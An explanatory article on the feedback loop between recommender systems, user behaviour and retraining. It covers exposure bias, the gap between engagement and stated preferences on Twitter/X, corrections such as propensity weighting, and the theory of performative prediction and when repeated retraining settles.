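# The feedback loop between adaptive systems, user behaviour and training data, and why no party steers it

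## What is the feedback loop and what are its parts?

An adaptive system is software that changes its behaviour in response to recorded human behaviour. Video feeds, online shops, navigation apps and chatbots trained on user ratings are all adaptive systems. Such a system records what people do, infers what they want, and acts on that inference. Its makers then retrain it on the behaviour that follows, some of which would not have happened without the system's earlier actions. This cycle is the feedback loop. People also pick up habits and tastes from the system. Because the system and its users change each other, it is hard to tell where the loop is heading, and harder to tell who, if anyone, directs it.

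### One evening with a video feed

The most familiar case is the recommender, an adaptive system that chooses which items to show each user. A fictional viewer opens a short-video app at nine in the evening. She watches a film about restoring old bicycles to the end, then swipes past a comedian after three seconds. Her app works the way the engineers and owners of two real apps, TikTok and its Chinese rival Kuaishou, describe their systems.

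The app first measures how the user responds to each video. Many social networks ask new users whom they want to follow, but TikTok relies on signals such as how long someone watches. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues observe in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* that this leaves users less explicit control. When videos play automatically, there is also no click to record, so *KuaiRand* (2022), a research dataset from Kuaishou, treats viewing time as an important sign of satisfaction. According to *RECAP* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), Kuaishou's production system counts a play of more than seven seconds, or a play to the end, as an "effective view". It counts a video that appeared on the screen but fell short of that as a negative. Under this rule, the bicycle film is an effective view and the comedian's video is a negative.

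Implicit feedback is behaviour that engineers read as a sign of preference, although nobody asked the user for an opinion. A star rating, by contrast, is explicit feedback. Engagement is the broader word for measured use, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Zhao and colleagues warn that the format of a video, the context in which it appears and the viewer's inertia all affect whether she watches or skips it. A video can also pass the seven-second test by playing on a phone that nobody is watching. Still, platforms collect a great deal of this evidence. *Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations* (2023) reports that the average Kuaishou user watched 133.7 videos a day, and that all users together accounted for 46 billion plays a day.

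Next the system infers what might interest the viewer. TikTok explains that its models estimate how likely she is to take actions such as liking, sharing, finishing or skipping each candidate video, and combine the estimates into one score. The system also uses other people's behaviour. If a stranger engaged with two of the same videos as she did, the system may predict that she will also engage with a third that the stranger watched. In the Kuaishou design of Zhao and colleagues, a language model also keeps a written profile of each user's interests and revises it after every batch of up to 50 effective views. It adds a new interest only if at least two videos support it, so one bicycle film would not be enough.

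Then the system acts. It ranks the candidates by score, replaces some that are too similar, applies a few fixed rules and shows what remains. By ten o'clock our viewer has seen six more films about bicycles and finished four. This gives the system new measurements, but she could react only to what it showed her. The resulting distortion in the data is called exposure bias.

The last step is retraining, which means fitting the model again on newly collected data and deploying the result. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports training on about 18 billion samples a day. It also notes that the items in the initial training data are those the previous recommender had shown to users, so a model that merely fits this data cannot exceed its predecessor's limits. Kuaishou's remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own candidates and is trained to favour those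 with a high reward score. A second model calculates this score, having learned from clicks, likes and viewing to predict what users will respond to, so the remedy still depends on recorded behaviour.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, describe the same cycle as three parts, user, data and model, connected by three stages. Collection leads from user to data, learning from data to model, and serving from model back to user. Their collection stage corresponds to measuring, and their serving stage to acting. Their learning stage includes both the inference about our viewer and the retraining of the model, which are worth separating because they happen at different speeds and affect different people.

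### Two speeds

Her own profile changes almost at once. *Real-time Short Video Recommendation on Mobile Devices* (2022) describes a recommender that adjusts the videos still waiting on the phone each time the user reacts to one. The model doesn't need to change, because it returns a different list when it receives a new input.

Retraining changes the function itself, so it changes the predictions for everybody. Suppose that many people like our viewer finish bicycle films. The retrained model may then give such films a higher score for a man in another city who has never watched one but resembles these viewers in other ways, even though he did nothing to cause the change.

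*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a system that updates at two speeds, built by TikTok's developer ByteDance for its BytePlus Recommend product. Part of the model is a set of very large tables with entries for individual users and items. A minute of traffic changes only a small share of these entries, and ByteDance copies those to the live servers about once a minute. The rest of the model is a neural network that every prediction passes through. Its weights change slowly, and ByteDance copies them once a day, when traffic is low.

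The split between one user and the crowd is not perfectly clean, because each video also has an entry in the fast tables, so a burst of viewing can alter its chances with everyone within minutes. The shared model can also change quickly. *KuaiFormer* (2024), a model that picks out candidate videos at Kuaishou, receives new parameters every few minutes or faster, and the company's *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a system for more than 400 million users that sends out updated parameters in real time. Some designs use both speeds. In *Recommendation as Generation* (2026), Kuaishou trains its model of user interests continuously but updates the models that generate personalised video advertisements periodically, in batches. Whether a change affects one user's predictions or everyone's is therefore a better way to tell the two kinds apart than how fast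 it happens.

Companies have a reason to update their models often, because frequent updates improve predictions of what users will click. Liu and colleagues measured the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one. On a public dataset, this was 79.66 per cent with updates every five hours and 79.80 per cent with updates every half hour, against roughly 79.4 per cent without updates. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved the measure by 14 to 18 per cent on each of seven days. These are gains in predicting what people do next, on data from the same running service, and they don't measure whether anyone was better served.

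### What closes the loop

Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, use "feedback" to mean a mutual reaction between people and software that changes the software "without further involvement from engineers". Engineers chose the seven-second rule, what the system predicts and when it updates. After that, incoming logs move bicycles up the rankings without anyone at the company having to decide that they should rise.

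Matias and Wright note that this kind of feedback can involve one person or a million. A predictive keyboard adapts to a single writer while its suggestions influence that writer's choice of words. Reddit's rankings combine the votes of many people. Matias and Wright's most troubling example is the Strategic Subjects List, a ranking of people that the Chicago police used until 2020. The software used records of police encounters and ranked people higher if they had more contact with police. Officers followed the list, so it influenced where they went and what the next round of records contained.

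Weather forecasters can refit their model every day on new measurements, but this creates no feedback loop, because the forecast affects neither the rain nor what the gauges record. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls a system closed-loop if its outputs return as inputs and open-loop if they do not. Retraining alone does not close the loop if new training data arrive regardless of the system's decisions. A navigation app, by contrast, can affect the traffic it reports on. When it reports that a road is fast, drivers take that road and it slows down. Prediction that changes the outcome it predicts is called performative prediction, which is also the name of the mathematical theory of such cases.

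Pagan and colleagues distinguish five routes by which a decision can come back. Applied to a feed, the choice of videos can change

- who stays on the app,
- what a viewer really likes,
- what her record shows about her, even if her tastes have not moved,
- how she responds to the item at hand, and
- which reactions enter the training data.

Several routes can operate at once, and none always pushes the system the same way. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with two groups of users. When recommendations influenced users' opinions, their interests moved to the extremes. When recommendations affected only click histories, an initial underestimate of one group's interest disappeared. The simulated users follow very simple rules, so the results show only what a closed loop can do, but they are enough to rule out the common assumption that feedback always makes a bias worse.

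The feedback loop also complicates the usual explanation for frequent retraining. Liu and colleagues justify it by concept drift, the tendency of data to change over time, which they attribute to users whose interests shift from one minute to the next. But the recommender may cause some of the drift itself. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs, and a log of views alone is not enough to distinguish it from a spontaneous change of taste. If retraining a model on the data it induces produces the same model again, the model is a stable point. Retraining may not reach one, because the user is learning too. User and system are then coupled learners, each learning from the other's changing behaviour.

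### The loop as a research subject

Matias called for a new science of collective human–algorithm behaviour in a *Nature* comment, *Humans and algorithms work together — so study them together* (2023). In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) propose such a field, between AI and complexity science. They define coevolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other, and they put the feedback loop at its centre. They acknowledge that librarians, friends and television advertisements have always influenced people's choices, but argue that recommenders are new because several features have grown at the same time: the systems are everywhere, are persuasive, record every suggestion and choice, handle an extraordinary number of interactions, and are fast, partly because companies can retrain them with little or no human oversight.

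Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that follow the whole loop; most examine only how recommendations affect users. The available data typically show what people chose but not what the platform had recommended beforehand. They also don't show how often platforms retrain their models, although ByteDance and Kuaishou have published update schedules for particular systems. Those schedules don't replace the linked records that Pedreschi and colleagues ask for, which would show at every round what the platform recommended, how users reacted and how the model then changed.

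This line of work continues, largely through models. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues simulate a loop with implicit feedback, periodic retraining and users who accept only some recommendations. Three of them also co-wrote the coevolution paper. *Social Physics*, a manifesto from October 2026, credits the coevolution work with formalising the feedback view of recommendation.

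### What steering would take

Pedreschi and colleagues call many of the loop's social outcomes "unintended". Whether anyone could bring about an intended one depends on what counts as steering. As a working definition, a party steers the loop if it can see where the loop is heading, has an intended outcome for it, and has and uses a means of bringing that outcome about. Counting any influence as steering would be too broad, because every user's swipe would then qualify.

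Each condition can fail while the others hold. Matias and Wright recount that in 2012 Instagram, under pressure from mental-health groups, restricted searches for content that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. Instagram had a goal and a way to act on it, but the promoters adapted to the restrictions and gained popularity. Matias and Wright conclude that change may have to come from the algorithm, from people, or from both.

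Zhao and colleagues report that their profile system raised average usage time per user by 0.139 per cent in a seven-day test. A company that selects changes for their effect on usage time can decide what to do next. It is less clear that it is aiming for a particular long-term outcome, because usage time does not determine what viewers will be watching, or will have come to like, after a few hundred rounds.

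TikTok's American business is a recent example of how hard it can be for outsiders to see whether a system has been retrained. In January 2026 ByteDance announced a joint venture with non-Chinese investors which, as Fortune (2026) reported, was to retrain the recommendation algorithm using only US data. In a statement on the website of the investment firm Silver Lake, the venture promises to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm, publicly presenting retraining as something it controls. Four months after the deal, the Office of Senator Markey complained in a letter that the venture had released little further information about these safeguards, with no timetable and no report on progress, which leaves a legislator unable to tell whether the retraining has happened.

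The loop might be steered by the system itself, which could push users in some direction because it is trained towards a reward signal; by the company that owns it; by users, singly or together; or by outsiders such as researchers and regulators. Steering might also be divided, with one party able to see what the loop is doing and another able to change it. The viewer with the bicycles can influence her own feed a little, since TikTok lets her mark a video "Not interested", but she has no way to find out how her evening's viewing affects the feed of the man in another city.

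## What does the system learn from behaviour that it helped to cause?

The app's log of the viewer's evening records seven bicycle films played and five finished. To choose tomorrow's videos, the system has to estimate what she likes from this log, and the estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The log reflects the app's earlier choices as well as her taste, a problem called exposure bias. She may also finish a video without being glad afterwards that she watched it. Better statistics can help with exposure bias, but they would not help with regret, even if the engineers knew exactly what every user would click on.

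### What a click count leaves out

Suppose two new videos each appeal to 10 per cent of viewers, but the app happens to show one 900 times and the other 100 times. The first gets 90 clicks and the second 10, so a system that counts clicks rates the first as nine times as popular. If it divides the next 1,000 showings in proportion to clicks, the first video again gets 900 and the second 100, and the new data seem to confirm the estimate. The accidental 9-to-1 lead persists but doesn't grow. If the system instead gives every showing to the video with the most clicks, the other video disappears after one round.

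Both videos have a click rate of 10 per cent, calculated by dividing clicks by impressions, the number of times the app showed each video. The second video's rate is less precise, with a standard error of 3 percentage points against 1 for the first, but a few hundred more showings would fix that.

For a video that nobody has seen, the same division gives zero over zero. The system has to assume a number, and some common training methods assume a bad one. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) learns by comparing items that a user has clicked with items that she has not. In *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*, Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) trained BPR with unclicked items drawn at random, which they treated as negatives. Such training data counts some items as dislikes even though the user never saw them. Chen and colleagues trace this exposure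 bias to the popularity of items and the user's own background as well as to the system's choices.

Dividing clicks by showings also fails to measure appeal if appeal depends on exposure. People may like a song more, or a joke less, after repeated exposure, so a click rate measured over 900 showings may not hold over 100, and there is no single level of appeal for the system to estimate.

Early accidents can have large effects once the system retrains on the results. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* describes simulations from 2022 in which a recommender learned from choices that its recommendations had prompted. The recommender made erroneous recommendations, and the popularity of the same item varied widely between runs.

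### Behaviour and considered preference

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they choose. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question this inference with the example of a bowl of crisps at a party. If a guest eats nearly all of them, the host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it. If the bowl held salad, the host might well be right to conclude that the guest wanted more.

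Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and take the preferences of the reflective self to be the real ones. The user sees a series of items. While she still wants them, each is worth $\bar v$ to her on average, and she gives up $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she wants more with probability $q$. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but she may not leave at once. Each item has a probability $p$, which they call "moreishness", of triggering her impulsive self, and then she moves on to the next without making a decision.

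A session therefore has a part that she wants, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and a part that she doesn't, which lasts $p/(1-p)$. Her expected session length $T$ and expected net benefit $S$ are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the expected benefit is below zero, she stays away altogether. The company can observe $T$ but has no way to observe $S$. With illustrative values of $\bar v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$, and with $p$ and $q$ rounded, the formulas give:

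| The company's choice of videos | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Videos that hold her interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish videos | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more moreish videos | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

A rise from 10 to 14 items could mean that the user is better off or much worse off. If the company keeps making its selection more moreish, her sessions get longer until her benefit reaches zero, and she quits after the next small increase. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the selection that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

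The company in the model wants to make its users happy, so the argument does not depend on greed. A well-meaning browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed by past activity would make the same mistake. Impulses are not always harmful in the model either. If videos that are more moreish are also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. The weakest premise is probably that the reflective self is always right. Real platforms also record far more than session length, and Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a little additional data could help a company work out what kind of content it has.

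### Asking users what they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied how far engagement and considered preference diverged on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their personalised feed while hiding them from view. For comparison, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like this one on Twitter. Because the comparison feed came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, those choices alone could not explain a difference between the two feeds.

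Users rated the algorithm's selection of tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement partly reflects what people say they want. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and its selection as a whole contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the personalised feed. Anyone who treated time as a measure of preference would have missed the dissatisfaction with political content.

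Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. However, nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so stated preferences have biases too. The pool of tweets was also small, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it. The participants came from a crowd-working site and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The loop also affected the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

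Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a related gap on the same platform, now called X, and suggest how the gap could reinforce itself. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' own, at −0.15. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans).

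People often reply in order to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with posts she dislikes may therefore be training the system to send her more of them, which would provoke more replies. Epstein and colleagues propose this loop as an explanation but have not tested it causally. Their data on personal engagement cover only 961 labelled events from 149 people. In a replication, the values the algorithm promoted aligned slightly with those of Republicans.

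### One log, two histories

Imagine the log of the viewer with the bicycles runs for six months. In January the app showed her 10 bicycle films and she finished 4. In June it showed her 60 and she finished 36, so her completion rate rose from 40 to 60 per cent. She may have come to like bicycles, or her tastes may not have changed at all. Suppose she has always finished four out of five films about restoring bicycles and none about racing. If half of January's films and three quarters of June's were about restoration, her completion rates would be exactly 40 and 60 per cent.

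A log with the single label "bicycles" fits both histories. Engineers can add a finer label, but the same doubt then arises about different sorts of restoration film. Returning the app to January's mixture would help distinguish the histories, but the log does not contain that experiment. Her completion rate would fall to 40 per cent if her tastes were fixed, and stay higher if she had grown fonder of bicycles.

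Statisticians call this an identification problem, because an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would not settle it. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) model observed ratings as the sum of the ratings users would have given anyway and the ratings the recommender caused. They say that recovering the first from the sum "is impossible without strong modeling assumptions". This is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to steer the loop, because it can't tell from its logs alone whether it is discovering users' tastes or forming them.

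An early simulation illustrates how easily fixed tastes can look like changing ones. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose preferences never changed. In each round, every user picked one item, based partly on what they knew of their own preferences and partly on how high the recommender had ranked the item. The researchers tested four ordinary recommendation methods, random recommendations, and an "ideal" recommender that had access to everyone's true preferences. To measure how alike users' behaviour became, they paired each user with the one the recommender identified as most similar, then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had.

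When the recommender trained only once, this overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When it retrained after every round, the overlap kept rising past the ideal level, with no corresponding gain for users. The users who benefited least from the recommendations generally had the most homogenised behaviour. An observer who saw only the logs might have thought that people's tastes were converging.

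The result depends partly on how users are paired for comparison. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months replicating the simulation and at first mistakenly paired users by their true preferences instead of by the recommender's estimate of them, a difference of one line in hundreds. In that version, two of the recommendation methods made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the replication in *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a simulation tool, averaged 400 trials for each method where the original had used ten. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, and all four ordinary methods still increased the overlap, so that part of the original result does not depend on the choice of pairs. A simulation with fixed tastes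 can't show whether real platforms reduce collective diversity.

### Weighting by the chance of exposure

Dividing clicks by impressions works if the app shows each video to a similar audience, but a personalised feed is designed to show different videos to different people. In a town of 500 cyclists and 500 other people, suppose a video appeals to 30 per cent of the cyclists and 2 per cent of the others, or 16 per cent of the town. The app shows it to 90 per cent of the cyclists and 10 per cent of the others, and gets 135 clicks from 450 cyclists and one click from 50 others. Clicks divided by impressions come to 27 per cent, far above the 16 per cent of the town that the video appeals to.

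The propensity of an item is the probability that the app shows it to a given user, here 0.9 for cyclists and 0.1 for everyone else. Propensity weighting divides each click by this probability. The cyclists' clicks then count as 135/0.9 = 150 and the single other click as 1/0.1 = 10, which gives 160 clicks among 1,000 people, the correct 16 per cent. But weighting also makes the estimate noisier. If no non-cyclist had happened to click, the estimate would have been 15 per cent, and with a propensity of 0.001 one click would count as 1,000.

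*Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) offers a practical way to apply this idea to recommenders. It separates the model of who sees or rates what from the model of how much they like it. Engineers can then use any reasonable method to estimate the propensities and, the paper conjectures, keep many of their existing rating models. In a preliminary trial within their simulation, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both raise users' benefit and reduce homogenisation.

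The method requires every item to have some chance of appearing and an accurate record of that chance. Jadidinejad and colleagues doubt that real systems can easily meet these conditions. If a feed always shows only the highest-scoring videos, all the others have a propensity of zero, and weighting cannot correct for clicks they had no chance to receive.

### Showing things on purpose to find out

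A recommender explores when it sometimes shows items it is unsure about to learn how people respond. Jadidinejad and colleagues tested exploration using data from a 15-day period in which Yahoo showed visitors to its front page randomly chosen news articles. They replayed these visits through a recommender and kept only those in which it would have picked the article the visitor actually saw. This gave them roughly the log the recommender would have collected itself, which they could compare with the random log.

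They then compared BPR with a rival ranking method, WARP, using a score that is higher when clicked articles appear nearer the top of the list. WARP scored higher on the random data (0.240 to 0.222), but BPR scored higher on data collected by a BPR recommender (0.852 to 0.839). The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the reversal is only suggestive, but it fits a warning from Chaney and colleagues that tests on a recommender's own logs favour new models that resemble the old one. A company that relies on such tests could keep choosing models similar to its current one for years.

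When the BPR recommender chose articles at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one, the two methods performed almost equally, at 0.796 and 0.797. Most of the test scores fell, in one case from 0.80 to 0.58. Jadidinejad and colleagues attribute the fall to a crude exploration strategy and suggest trying better ones. Part of it may reflect a harder test, because clicks are easier to predict when the log covers a narrow selection of articles. Even so, exploration has a real drawback, since some users must see items that the system expects them to like less. But it also produces evidence about neglected items, which reweighting an old log cannot supply.

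### Adjusting for the loop itself

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, extend weighting to a system that retrains many times. They want to estimate $P(R \mid \mathrm{do}(A))$, the distribution of users' ratings $R$ if someone set the recommendations $A$ from outside, regardless of past behaviour. In their diagram of the loop, past ratings affect new recommendations only through the model's current estimate of users' preferences. It is therefore enough to weight each rating by the inverse of the probability that the model, with its estimates at the time, would have recommended that item. The company can calculate this probability from its own model. If the probability is zero because a rule forbids showing the same item twice, the method uses the user's response from another round.

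This works only if each user had some chance of seeing each item in at least one round, recommending one item does not affect the ratings of others in the same round, and a user's response to an item stays the same over time. The last condition assumes that the viewer has not grown fonder of bicycles. Krauth and colleagues point out that engineers can add a model of how tastes change, but then they have to specify its form themselves.

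On a simulated benchmark, the mean squared error of predictions was 2.00 without correction, 1.90 with an earlier correction and 1.82 with this method. In other simulations, a model that learned from randomly chosen items still did better in most cases. Krauth and colleagues also re-created the simulated world of Chaney and colleagues. To their surprise, they found less homogenisation with feedback than with random training data, and their correction increased homogenisation. Removing the loop's effect from the data is evidently a different goal from keeping people's choices varied.

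Sinha and colleagues try to work from much less information, a single table of ratings with no dates and no record of what the system recommended. They assume that the recommender uses similarities between items, users accept its suggestions at a constant rate $\alpha$, average ratings stay roughly the same, and people's own preferences outweigh the recommender's influence. Under these assumptions, a shared pattern of taste with true strength $s$ appears in the data with strength $s/(1-\alpha s^2)$. If $\alpha = 1$, a pattern of strength 0.5 appears as 0.67 and one of strength 0.8 as 2.2, so the loop exaggerates strong patterns much more than weak ones. Inverting the formula gives an estimate of the original ratings.

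The method flagged 4 to 5 per cent of ratings as influenced in data from Jester, a joke-rating service without a recommender, and 27 per cent at Netflix. Across three increasingly large datasets from the film site MovieLens, the figure rose from 28 to 38 per cent. The order is plausible, but the percentages are hard to take literally. Sinha and colleagues themselves call the untouched ratings "a convenient fiction", and the method also flagged 11 per cent in a music experiment that had no recommender and did not show people how often others had downloaded each song.

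All of these methods correct for exposure. With perfect corrections, the system could accurately predict how likely the viewer is to finish any video, including those it has never shown her, but not which videos she would rather have skipped. Platforms collect some evidence of this through surveys. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that this can bring more users back. But survey answers are far scarcer than clicks and harder to predict, and engagement still dominates the rankings.

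## Where does repeated retraining lead?

The simplest response to logs shaped by the system's own influence is to ignore the problem and keep retraining. Whether this process ever settles is a version of an old question in economics. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied in 1954 with an argument that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) present as a graph in their survey *Performative Prediction*. The graph is a square whose horizontal axis is the share of the vote that a pollster publicly predicts for a candidate, and whose vertical axis is the share she then gets. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must cross the diagonal, where the two shares are equal, so at least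 one prediction would come true even though every voter has heard it.

So a self-consistent prediction exists if people respond without sudden jumps, but retraining may not find it, and it may not be a good prediction to end up with. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field of the same name, took up both problems for machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person or item.

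### Stable and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues start from a distribution map. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of a model, the numbers that training adjusts. The map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that the company would see after deploying that model. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts a data point $z$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about itself:

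$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, because the model affects both the predictions and the data. Retraining takes account of only one of these effects. Its formal version, repeated risk minimisation, is

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{now}})}\,\ell(z;\phi),$$

where $\phi$ runs over all the models that the company could choose. Each round takes the data that the current model produced and finds the best fit to them, as if the new model would not change them again. A stable point is a model that this step returns unchanged. An optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk, and the two generally differ.

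Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, an example that can be adapted to a feed. Suppose the viewer with the bicycles finishes a restoration film with a probability of 70 per cent, plus one fifth of the amount by which the app's prediction exceeds 50 per cent, because the app gives more prominence to films it predicts she will finish. For racing films, the probability is 30 per cent, minus one fifth of the amount by which the prediction falls below 50 per cent. If the app predicts 75 per cent for restoration films, she finishes 75 per cent of them, so retraining does not change the prediction.

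Yet a model that predicts 83.3 per cent has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, although she then finishes only 76.7 per cent. The exaggeration makes her behaviour slightly more one-sided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Retraining would not produce this model, and if the company deployed it anyway, the next few rounds would bring the prediction back down to 75 per cent.

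A model can therefore predict well in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the model to behaviour as it is, while steering means moving behaviour to where the model's loss is lower. A model can steer behaviour without anyone having decided how people should behave.

A stable point is also much easier to recognise than an optimal one. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a company can check for stability by retraining once on its current data. To check for optimality, it would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the incoming data never give a reason to change the model, even if a much better one exists.

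### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions, each with its own constant.

- **Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$.** If engineers move the parameters by a distance of 1, the data move by at most $\varepsilon$. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one heap of data into the other.
- **Strong convexity, $\gamma$.** As a function of the parameters, the loss is a bowl with a curvature of at least $\gamma$ everywhere, so the data pin down the best model firmly.
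- **Smoothness, $\beta$.** If a data point moves by 1, the slope of the loss changes by at most $\beta$. Small changes in the data therefore pull only weakly on the model.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable point from any start, and after $k$ rounds

$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \|\theta_0 - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|,$$

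where $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ is the stable point. The idea of the proof is to follow one change around the loop. A change of 1 in the model moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$, and in a bowl of curvature $\gamma$ this shifts the lowest point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that number is 0.5, every round at least halves the distance to the stable point, and ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of it.

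Weak influence alone does not guarantee that retraining settles. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight slope instead of a bowl, and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 for ever, however slightly the model affects the data. When the loss is bowl-shaped and does not change too abruptly with the data, weak influence also means that every stable point lies close to every optimal one, so a company that simply keeps retraining ends up with a nearly optimal predictor.

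Real platforms may not meet the theorem's conditions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the restrictions on influence "patently false in practice". The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever people have seen before, which excludes users whose tastes change.

Outside the regime, when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1, stable points still exist under mild conditions. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one, even approximately, is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This is true even when the loss is a simple square and the data respond linearly. The researchers also proved that any procedure built from retraining steps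 can need exponentially many of them.

### Predicting watch time

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong influence. His running example is a platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch a video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. In slightly simplified notation, the actual watch time is $s + b f$, where $f$ is the predicted time, $s$ is a part that doesn't depend on the prediction, and $b$ is the number of extra minutes that each predicted minute brings about. Retraining with squared loss makes the next prediction equal to the watch time just observed:

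$$f_{t+1} = s + b f_t.$$

If the stable part is 2 minutes and the first prediction is 10, then with $b = 0.5$ the predictions fall towards 4 minutes, where prediction and outcome agree. With $b = 1.2$ they grow without limit. There is still a stable point, at −10 minutes, but retraining moves the predictions away from it.

Engineers can prevent the explosion with regularisation, which adds a penalty for large predictions, $\delta f^2$, to the loss. They normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it damps the feedback. The update becomes $f_{t+1} = (s + b f_t)/(1+\delta)$, which settles at $s/(1+\delta-b)$ whenever $b$ lies between 0 and $1+\delta$.

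| Round | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 1.2$ | $b = 1.2$, penalty $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 18.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 24.56 | 4.12 |
| Prediction settles at | 4 | – | 2.5 |
| Actual watch time there | 4 | – | 5 |

With the penalty, the model's predictions converge but are inaccurate, because it keeps predicting 2.5 minutes while people watch for 5. Nobody chose any of these endpoints. The 4 minutes result from how people respond to prominence, and the 5 minutes are a side effect of a penalty that engineers add to stop the predictions from growing without limit.

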